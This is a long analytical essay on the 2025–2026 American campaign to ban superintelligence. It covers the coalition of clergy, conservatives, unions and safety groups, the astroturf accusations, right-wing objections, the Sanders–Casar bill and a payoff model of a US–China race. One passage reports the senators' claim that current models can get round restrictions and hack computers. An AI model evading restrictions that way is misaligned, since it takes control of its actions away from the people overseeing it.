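The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released the 2019 statement that described stewardship as a task for humanity alone. Christianity Today (2019) reported that about 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including J. D. Greear, then the convention's president. They denied that technology could have human worth or moral agency, and hoped to prepare churches for AI before its effects reached them. The statement is evidence of how Southern Baptist leaders reasoned about machines, but not of their views on a ban proposed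 in 2025, because it was published more than three years before ChatGPT.

Other large religious bodies took part in the debate without joining the call for a ban. Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, signed the May letter, which asked for an advisory council. Gerrit Gong, an elder of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, represented his church at the Rome summit, where he gave the address *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The National Association of Evangelicals published an essay warning that AGI and superintelligence raise "serious concerns" faster than theologians and policymakers can deal with them. The essay urged Christians to help shape the discussion but did not propose a ban, although the association's president had signed a call for one.

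## Who built the alliance, and how firm is it?

The Future of Life Institute did the most to bring conservatives, clergy and AI safety advocates together. Its staff had been meeting religious leaders for more than a year before the 2025 Statement. In 2026 it organised a longer declaration with labour unions and progressive groups, and then an assembly in Washington. A second safety group, the Center for AI Safety, set up Humans First, which launched as a cross-party campaign and became a conservative one about a month later. Critics on the right call all this astroturf, a campaign that its backers disguise as spontaneous public support. They are mostly correct about who built Humans First, but they have little evidence that the best-known conservatives took their views from donors.

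### The outreach to churches

About 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, yet their views were largely missing from discussions of how AI should develop. The Future of Life Institute gives this as the reason for its religious outreach in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, which lists the institute's meetings. In July 2024 it held a workshop in Cambridge for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers and another at the Museum of the Bible in Washington. That October Max Tegmark told a Vatican forum that the Catholic Church should draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and "the hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI".

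Johnnie Moore launched the evangelical letter to Trump at a Washington conference on 21 May 2025, where he and Tegmark spoke on a panel moderated by the institute's head of religious work. Perrigo reported that the institute's representatives also passed the letter to journalists. The letter's main distinction is between useful tools and machines nobody can control, and Tegmark had drawn the same distinction at the Vatican seven months earlier. This suggests he influenced the letter, though he is very unlikely to have contributed the claim that America must win the AI race.

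The institute also gave money to Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative that held a meeting in Salt Lake City in November 2025, where Gerrit Gong spoke. It paid for a project on AI for faith communities, which the Institute for Security and Technology announced in *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. It then offered religious groups between $30,000 and $300,000 each for projects on the race to AGI, with a deadline of 2 February 2026.

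### Five organisations

Churches were one part of the Future of Life Institute's wider plan to build public support for AI safety. In early 2025 the institute was taking applications for up to $5 million in grants for this work. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* says that many lawmakers understood the risks but felt little pressure to act because they did not believe voters were worried. The institute wanted professional organisers and invited projects aimed at "specific political groups", though it was unlikely to fund anything "overly partisan". The projects it chose included work with German and Greek trade unions, parents and Buddhists, so it was not recruiting only on the right.

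| Organisation | Founded | Leading figures | Known funding | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark | Mainly one very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence, and regulation of other AI |
| American Security Foundation and Fund | Fund active by September 2023 | Mark Beall, Tyler Deaton | Unclear; the Foundation sought $6.45 million over three years | Government attention to AI safety as a national security problem |
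| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2025 | Brendan Steinhauser | Unclear | Safeguards on advanced AI, and freedom for states to regulate |
| Institute for Family Studies | Before the AI debate | Michael Toscano, on technology | $550,000 from the Future of Life Institute for its AI project | AI that serves families and workers |
| Humans First | January 2026 | Amy Kremer; formerly Joe Allen | A loan from the Center for AI Safety | Government testing of models, no AI money in politics, a halt to data centres |

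The American Security Foundation is a charity, and the American Security Fund is its lobbying arm. The Foundation hosted the Rome summit where Moore and Walter Kim signed their joint statement, so it connects the evangelical signatories with Beall, who signed the 2025 Statement himself. The U.S. Senate's lobbying register describes the Fund as a nonprofit "advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity". The Foundation's *Organization Overviews* asks donors for $2.25 million of the $6.45 million to fund a communications hub that would make AI safety a "mainstream, non-partisan concern".

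Thomas Larsen, who assessed the Fund for a possible grant, wrote more bluntly in unfinished notes that its plan was "to use funding to create momentum for AI Safety on the right" by paying think tanks, academics, media and politicians. He was enthusiastic about the lobbying and called Beall and Deaton "deeply mission aligned". The notes describe the Fund's plans, but not how much money it raised or who received any.

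Brendan Steinhauser was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. He launched the Alliance for Secure AI in June 2025 to educate the public, policymakers and journalists, according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. That month, in Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025), he warned conservatives that AGI could help big technology companies and the government spy on citizens and silence dissent, and he recalled the 2013 National Security Agency surveillance scandal. His argument supports limits on surveillance at least as much as limits on superintelligence. The Alliance opposed both the moratorium on state AI laws and Trump's December order against them, according to *Alliance for Secure AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In March 2026 it opened a website that counts job losses attributed to AI.

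The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that studies marriage and children, had an audience on the right well before anyone asked it about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute lists the think tank's "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project in *2025 Grants* and gives the grant amount as $550,000 in *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). Toscano, who directs the think tank's technology work, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

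Of the five, only the Future of Life Institute has made a ban on superintelligence its best-known demand.

### Humans First

By May 2025, Joe Allen, then still working for *War Room*, was summing up his views as "Humans First." That year he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, and by his account they began discussing a new group in the summer. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. Transformer's main funder, the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, has also given millions to the Center for AI Safety.

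The group launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left, and Amy Kremer led the right. Kremer had been prominent in the Tea Party, founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Members of the Center for AI Safety had asked Steinhauser who could lead conservatives, and he recommended Kremer for her skill at gathering crowds, though she had no comparable record on AI.

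About 75 people came to one of the group's early meetings, in a Manhattan church. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from eleven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Spitfire News reported that the audience seemed to lean liberal and that all three of the group's speakers came from left-wing organising. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

A month later Humans First became a conservative organisation chaired by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she called the cross-party version a good idea that could not work in practice, because left and right use different words and organise differently. In Transformer's view, criticism from people close to Trump also played a significant part. That is plausible, because a group that shared an office with Harris's supporters would have had little chance of persuading him. Allen,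 who wanted a nonpartisan movement, left over the split. The left wing was to become a separate organisation, but McCoy departed too.

Kremer then hired veterans of Trump's campaigns and turned to local fights over data centres, the large computer facilities that AI companies need. At a protest in New Jersey that July, Transformer found more than 30 people of mixed politics, few of whom knew much about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop one data centre, so the turnout shows public support for that cause but not for banning superintelligence.

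### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

While the Center for AI Safety was setting up Humans First, the Future of Life Institute was preparing a broader successor to the 2025 Statement. About 90 church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers met at a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that attendees did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Nguyen dated the meeting to early January, but the institute's copy of the text gives 26 to 28 January. Tegmark had personally invited many of the attendees. He had also spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who missed the meeting but helped with the draft.

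The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen this was deliberate, because companies' interests tended to take over such discussions. In 2017, by contrast, the institute wrote its Asilomar principles for AI research with the industry's help, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed them.

The result, published on 4 March, is a list of 33 principles covering human control, monopolies, children and families, personal liberty, and companies' legal responsibility for harm. Attendees voted on the positions, and each won at least 94% approval. This agreement is less surprising because Tegmark chose whom to invite, and many of the principles are broad. Few people who would attend a meeting about the dangers of AI would oppose sharing prosperity or protecting children. But some of the principles would burden companies, including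 criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

The superintelligence principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the ban in the 2025 Statement with one small change. The Statement's ban lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", while the Declaration's lasts until they agree that it "can be done" that way. The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists without predicting whether any company would use it. It would also leave the public's consent as the main protection against a careless developer. There is no sign that the drafters meant to weaken the demand.

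Signing the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also commits people to less than signing the 2025 Statement did. The Statement's only demand was a prohibition, so everyone who signed it endorsed one. The Declaration's signatories "agree with the spirit" of its principles, according to its preliminary sentence. Because the ban is one of 33 items, someone could sign for the clauses on children or liability while being unsure about the ban.

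The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's largest union federation, seems to have been in roughly that position. It signed but added a statement supporting the spirit of the principles and asking for stronger labour rights, collective bargaining and protection against displacement. The statement does not mention superintelligence and stresses AI's limitations, whereas a ban makes sense only if AI might one day have very few. The institute at first listed the whole federation as a signatory and later had to correct this.

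*“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Moore and Kim among the initial signatories, all of whom had signed in October. New organisations included the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. The release quotes Toscano praising the principles but does not mention the $550,000 grant. By a later count, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The industry was excluded from the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run AI at Microsoft, was among those who signed.

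Weingarten saw the Declaration as a way to put more pressure on lawmakers. She told Nguyen that her union could press them about children's safety on its own, but they would be more nervous if several unions, religious groups and some allies from the other party made the same demand. Turning that pressure into votes is difficult. As a charity, the Future of Life Institute may not campaign for candidates. Instead, it began an advertising campaign in February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million.

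On 15 September 2026 the institute brought the partners together again for the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Bernie Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie", according to Curi. He also called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon, who still supports Trump, spoke next. The two men attacked the power of technology companies in similar terms but asked for different policies, above all on China. Even so, appearing on the same stage in an election year is better evidence of an alliance than two names on a website, because each man risked annoying his own side.

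### Is it astroturf?

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, made the best-known accusation in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which The Dossier published in March. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its donors have paid for much of the research and campaigning on AI risk. Schachtel argued that EA's supporters were mostly Bay Area progressives whom conservatives would never trust, and so had built Humans First as a disguise. David Sacks shared the article during the group's meeting in Manhattan, and his post had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, also shared it.

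Schachtel's main evidence about Humans First is accurate. The people who incorporated it worked for the Center for AI Safety. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of Humans First, confirmed to NBC News that the Center had incubated the group and lent it money. The Center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, between November 2022 and early 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds that philanthropy and has invested in Anthropic. Schachtel complained that the Humans First website did not mention the group's founders. The group should have disclosed who started it, since it promises to put AI "in the hands of everyday people".

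Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Moskovitz, who had not given to the Center for several years, and that Humans First was already independent when she joined. Her claim about Moskovitz may well be true, but she told Transformer that the group had not repaid the Center's loan, and she would not say how large the loan was. Her claim about independence is hard to accept, since members of the Center were still looking for someone to lead the conservative wing when Steinhauser suggested her. The Center denied acting for effective altruists and wrote that the less influence effective altruists had on AI safety, the better.

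The accusation fits the Future of Life Institute less well. Schachtel called it another organisation funded by effective altruists, but Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, gave it only $626,000, in four grants between 2017 and 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in 2021, more than a thousand times as much. Tax data collected by Grantable put the institute's 2024 revenue at $21.3 million and its spending at $17.4 million. The institute has other links to effective altruism. One of the movement's websites advertised its call for religious projects, *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*, and filed it under "Building effective altruism" as well as AI safety.

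Other accusers offered weaker evidence. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump group, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years, and said they had hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". That total includes spending on left-of-centre politics and general grantmaking, so it doesn't show how much went to AI campaigns, let alone conservative ones. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of Humans First's photographs were AI-generated. A more serious complaint is that the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for AI safety laws in Republican states, does not disclose its donors, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported. Its spokesman answered that it works with both parties and that the public supports such laws, but neither point addresses who funds it.

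Larsen's notes on the American Security Fund are better evidence of a deliberate plan than anything Schachtel cited, because they show that at least one safety group set out to use donors' money to build support among conservatives. But the Senate's register openly described the Fund as an AI safety group, and paying for advocacy is normal in Washington. The Fund's critics would need to show that it hid its purpose or paid people to express views they did not hold.

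The money also came too late to explain the views of the most prominent supporters. Beck's warnings date from 2012, and Bannon hired Allen about four years before Allen met the Center's leaders. Allen told NBC News that he had been working on the subject for years and that any attempt to co-opt him would fail. He later showed some independence by leaving Humans First when he disagreed with its new direction. Schachtel allowed that Beck's and Bannon's scepticism might be genuine: "The coalition's architects didn't build these views. They harvested them." He offers no evidence that anyone paid either man to sign. He also overstates their connection to Humans First, because they signed the Future of Life Institute's Declaration.

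The timing is less clear for some of the others. Moore went from asking for an advisory council to asking for a prohibition while he was working with the institute. It probably influenced him, although he may still be sincere. Toscano's think tank accepted a large grant, but he was already campaigning about technology's effect on children, and the grant supported similar work. Kremer is the most likely to have taken up the cause only after the organisers recruited her. She says stories about chatbots manipulating children drew her in, and there is no particular reason to doubt her, but her conviction is much newer than Bannon's or Beck's.

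None of this shows how many conservatives Humans First represents. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, said he was confident that Trump would come to understand "what the base of his party wants". In *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Axios cites a source familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Barron and the source each had an interest in making these claims, and Humans First could be right about Trump's voters even if it has no access to him.

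### The quarrel over Geoffrey Miller's talk

Safety advocates also disagreed about how to win conservatives over. Many of these advocates belong to or came out of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. In his September 2025 talk, which he later posted on LessWrong, Miller included "Rationalists" among the people for whom superintelligence would be "the new prophet, savior, and god".

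Kaj Sotala, a member of the forum, replied that he had expected to support the talk strongly, because he thought speaking to conservatives in terms of their own values was an admirable aim. But he found it was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. He predicted that sympathetic listeners would discount the opinions of the people who had worked hardest to understand the technical problem. Miller, who considered stigma the strongest weapon available, answered that many rationalists and effective altruists were "very naive" and that "bad actors in the AI industry" were using them.

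Some safety advocates share part of Miller's suspicion. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies". Kokotajlo left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices. Miller had some evidence that his approach worked. He reported good questions after the talk, interest from conservative media and an interview with Allen. But he had chosen an audience already hostile to Silicon Valley, and nobody tested whether a gentler talk would have done as well.

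Sotala has the better argument about the ban itself. The 2025 Statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban, so its supporters need a public that trusts scientists who study AI. People persuaded by a campaign that treats those scientists as members of a cult won't trust their verdict. Such a campaign also condemns allies like Yudkowsky, who was calling for a halt long before Miller's audience had heard of the idea. And treating everyone in the industry as a traitor would discourage the company researchers who signed the Statement. Miller could answer that signatories who keep working on advanced AI do more harm through their work than good through their signatures, which is a fair challenge.

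The Future of Life Institute has so far taken a middle course. It excluded companies from the New Orleans meeting, but it still relies on Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and accepted Suleyman's signature. Harsh language also carries a political risk. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". He had an obvious interest in doing so, but supporters of a ban can expect the same charge after any future attack.

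### Where the partners agree and where they part

Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were all "fighting for the same thing". That is true of their general aim, which is to keep people in charge of AI and make companies answer for the harm it does. Allen was surprised at how quickly participants at the New Orleans meeting agreed that AI should not have legal personhood, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to it, and that weapons should not kill on a machine's decision alone. The partners also all distrust the handful of companies leading AI development.

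Supporters of the ban don't all share the fear that led safety advocates to propose it. Allen never believed that AI would cause the collective ruin that "doomers" predict, and thought their warnings were exaggerated but useful for building a movement. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks the risk to humanity's existence last among its worries about AI, below jobs and relationships. An alliance that depends on those other worries could lose members if Congress passed a strong law to protect children or workers but did not restrict superintelligence.

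Data centres already divide the partners. In late March 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed a national moratorium on building them, The Nation reported. Kremer planned a bus tour against them for September. ControlAI, a British safety group that wants superintelligence banned, opposes such a moratorium. It argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a moratorium would weaken the United States, while developers could still build dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres. ControlAI is right on the narrow question of superintelligence, but a planned data centre gives local people a target for protest that a future superintelligence doesn't.

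The partners may also come to disagree about models that companies publish for anyone to download. The American Security Foundation wanted to run a media campaign against open release, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is public. But restricting open release would concentrate control of the most capable systems, which is what Bannon and Sanders most object to. The Declaration opposes AI monopolies and demands strict control of powerful systems, and its signatories have not had to choose between the two.

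The conservative wing signed a call for a ban but has since asked for less. In May 2026, Kremer, Bannon and their allies wrote to Trump to request government testing of new models. Trump responded with a voluntary scheme for companies to share models before release. The Standard reported that Humans First welcomed the scheme but warned that companies could not be relied on to volunteer. Sanders, by contrast, wants the ban written into law.

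## What did opponents on the right say, and how were they answered?

Right-wing opponents of a ban argued that superintelligence is not a real prospect and that its danger is exaggerated. They also argued that enforcing a ban would give governments dangerous power, that a legal definition would catch AI already in use, and that China would continue if America stopped. Rapid progress in 2026 has made both the prospect of superintelligence and its danger harder to dismiss. The objection about China is the hardest to answer, because a country that thinks superintelligence is dangerous can still have good reason to race if it expects its rival to race.

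### An exaggerated danger

David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X on 9 August 2025, "Doomer narratives were wrong." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post, which is his fullest case that people had exaggerated the danger. He said "doomers" had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, but that five American companies instead had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. He added that AI models still could not set their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results.

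Sacks admitted that the situation could change, a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quoted. The competition had not changed much by November 2026. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, reported that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and came close on another. But close competition is poor evidence of safety, because several companies could approach superintelligence side by side, and each would have a reason to hurry. Sacks had argued against the prediction that one company would suddenly pull ahead, and the case for a ban does not depend on that prediction.

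Sacks also feared that corporations and the state would work together to use AI for censorship and control. Steve Bannon has a similar fear, but he wants the government to break up the large companies, whereas Sacks thought competition among them was already protecting the public.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the UN transcript, he listed it with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2025 Statement a month later, had briefed the same meeting. Kratsios gave no reason to think the risk was small, but he argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

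In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could cost America the race, according to Fortune (2026). By September he was questioning the motives of the people raising the alarm. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off a new push for AI laws, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the wider alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the coming elections and to growing competition from open-source AI. Trump went further and called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. The astroturf charge against Humans First at least had a known loan behind it, and the claim that a researcher staged a resignation needs evidence of that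 kind too.

The more serious version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. Jon Stokes wrote in TheBlaze that the largest AI companies warn about their technology falling into the wrong hands and then present themselves as the only developers anyone can trust. This is a reasonable suspicion about licensing, because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot. It is much less convincing about a ban on superintelligence, because the leading companies would have to give up the product they are trying to build, and smaller rivals could catch up while they waited. Basu reports that Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, and one plausible answer is that some of them believe their own warnings.

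Sacks also replied that these executives did not need Washington's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, treated this as decisive. It is a fair test of sincerity, and an executive who warns of disaster while speeding up owes the public an explanation. But a company that slows down alone will lose customers and staff to its rivals and will still be exposed to whatever they build. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Sacks told CBS News in September that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making AI safe, but this meant trusting the same companies he suspected of manipulating the public.

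### Doubts about superintelligence itself

Stokes, who doubts that superintelligence is possible, argued in early 2026 that AI researchers may be the worst people to ask how close it is, because they judge progress by benchmarks, standard tests on which companies compete for the highest score. His company builds writing tools on the latest models, but he still found it hard to get reliable, high-quality work from those models without close supervision.

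Evidence since then has weakened his case. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence the same month. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that this strengthened the view that companies were close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor by itself. The earliest forecasts they had heard were for the summer of 2027. Zvi thought it possible, but not certain, that superintelligent AI researchers would arrive within a year.

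Stokes could answer that benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, and that deciding which research is worth doing is harder. That is a fair reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but not to treat it as remote, because AI that can do most of a laboratory's well-specified work already shortens the time to the next advance.

If nobody can build superintelligence, a law against building it would do almost no harm. People who doubt it can be built would therefore have reason to object only if the law also restricted ordinary AI or gave its enforcers too much power.

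Supporters of a fast race cannot easily dismiss safety concerns by doubting that superintelligence is coming. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, identified Sacks, Kratsios and their colleague Sriram Krishnan as the leaders of the "accelerationists" in Washington. She summarised the accelerationists' view: if superintelligence is inevitable, America had better get there before China. Someone can reasonably be unsure whether superintelligence is coming, but it makes little sense to dismiss it as a fantasy when discussing safety and then cite it as a decisive prize to justify racing China.

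### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, used religious language to argue against restraint. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rises before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes them from recordings.

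Thiel describes the Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", whereas many people expect one who uses advanced technology. According to SpaceDaily, he said in the opening lecture, on 15 September, that the Antichrist would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

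In Thiel's argument, a leader talks constantly about the end of the world and promises what the First Letter to the Thessalonians calls "peace and safety". Frightened people then accept a Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to force everyone to live in peace. To stop a dangerous technology everywhere, that state would have to cover the whole world, and the Antichrist would use it to take over. Thiel thought parts of this system already existed in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money".

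Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and published a second essay on the subject with Sam Wolfe that July, in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that they took as their model the Antichrist that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov imagined in 1900, a gifted humanitarian who wins the world's gratitude before he rules it. In the essay, Thiel recalled that he had expected the Church to ignore him, but a priest had publicly wondered whether he should burn at the stake for heresy, as quoted in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026).

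That was evidently Paolo Benanti, the friar who had signed the 2025 Statement. He asked that question in the title of an essay for the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, according to Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026). Despite the title, the charge was mainly political. The Nerd Reich, a blog hostile to Thiel, quotes a passage in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* in which Benanti accused him of "heresy against the liberal consensus" and of challenging the foundations on which people live together. That criticises Thiel's politics but does not answer his claim that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide power.

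Lichtenberg also objected that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments, and that Palantir depends on light regulation of surveillance. The columnist Ross Douthat had suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could itself be a tool for the Antichrist. Thiel's interests are a reason to look hard at his argument, but they don't refute it. Lichtenberg's better criticism is that the argument ends debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist. Geoffrey Miller's demand that conservatives "label ASI as Evil" ends debate in the same way.

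Thiel's point is serious even without the theology, because an effective worldwide ban would need inspectors with access to data centres and some way to punish violators. If developers learned to build more capable systems with less computation, the inspectors would have to watch more and more people.

Inspection does not require a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries without governing any of them. Thiel also has to consider that whoever controls a superintelligence could have far more power than an inspectorate. He himself called America the natural candidate both for the Antichrist and for the "katechon", the force that holds the Antichrist back. If the American state could become either, a race that might give it control of a superintelligence is at least as dangerous as a treaty.

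### Catching AI already in use

In November 2026, Schlangen argued in Reason that the Sanders–Casar bill from that September would outlaw AI systems that companies already use.

The bill bans superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and having any one of them makes a system illegal. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said models can get round restrictions and hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. By their description, the bill would make the leading companies' current systems illegal.

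The ban covers anyone who develops, deploys, possesses or funds such a system, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An investor who ignored an obvious risk that a company's model had one of the six traits might therefore face prosecution.

This is the strongest objection to a particular law. The bill's supporters could reply that it deliberately covers today's best systems, because it also pauses the development of advanced AI. But then they are asking for much more than a ban on superintelligence, and voters who support the ban may not support the pause.

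The objection does not rule out every possible ban, but it does show why one is hard to draft. A law that applies only once superintelligence exists would come too late, while banning anything that might lead to it would also cover systems already on sale. A narrower bill could prohibit companies from letting an AI system train a more capable successor without human direction. Casar has moved in that direction, telling a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, however, he pointed back to the broader bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

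### The race with China

Even a well-drafted American law would not bind Chinese companies. The alliance behind the ban has never agreed on what to do about that, and its members' answers differ as much as its opponents' do.

| Person | Policy towards China | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Miller | Both countries stop | Both governments see that superintelligence would ruin them |
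| Johnnie Moore, in May 2025 | America wins the race, responsibly | Someone can win without losing control |
| Steve Bannon | Cut China off from American AI technology, then regulate at home | China cannot get there without American technology |
| Bernie Sanders | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | Both governments sign it and keep to it |
| Donald Trump | No brakes while America leads | The danger is small |

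Moore's position holds only if a country can race for useful AI without racing for superintelligence. But the same companies, chips and models serve both purposes, so a country that leads in one will probably lead in the other.

On 26 September 2026, after a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and people who wanted to slow down were trying to stop its progress (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). But a large lead is also the best reason to think that America could pause without falling behind.

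In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, Miller rejected the idea that anyone could win an AI arms race, saying the only winner would be the AI. "We're racing off a cliff," he said. He argued that once two players realise this, they can "easily coordinate" and stop, and that neither would be tempted to cheat because secretly building a superintelligence would be suicide.

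### A two-country example

To see how far Miller's argument goes, suppose America and China must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or stop. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative size matters. If both stop, each gets 0. A country that races alone and succeeds gets 10. If anyone's superintelligence causes a catastrophe, both get −90, even if one had stopped.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe. A country that races alone can then expect

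10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p* = 10 − 100*p*.

This is more than 0 only if *p* is below 10%. At 5%, racing alone is worth 5. At 20% it is worth −10, so a country that expected its rival to stop would do better to stop too. This supports Miller. Above 10%, neither country gains by cheating on a ban, even if it is certain it won't be caught.

So far, though, the country that stops loses nothing when its rival succeeds. Most people who worry about China think that it would lose a great deal, so suppose that the country left behind gets −20. Suppose also that when both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one country races or both do. America can then expect these results:

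| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 0 | −34 |
| America races | −10 | −22 |

The −34 comes from a 20% chance of −90 and an 80% chance of −20. The −22 comes from the same 20% chance of −90 and an 80% chance of −5, the average of winning (10) and losing (−20). China faces the same choices.

If China stops, America gets 0 by stopping and −10 by racing, so it does better to stop. If China races, America gets −22 by racing and −34 by stopping, so it does better to race. Stopping alone would not protect America from a Chinese catastrophe, and it would guarantee that America came second if the Chinese system worked. Both countries stopping and both racing are therefore stable outcomes. Each country would much prefer that both stop, but neither can bring that about alone.

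The result holds even when the chance of doom is high. Miller put that chance well above 50%. At exactly 50%, America's expected payoff against a racing China is −47.5 if it races and −55 if it stops, so racing is still better. But the result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If America's joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 34%, America would do better to stop even while China raced.

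### Shared beliefs and verification

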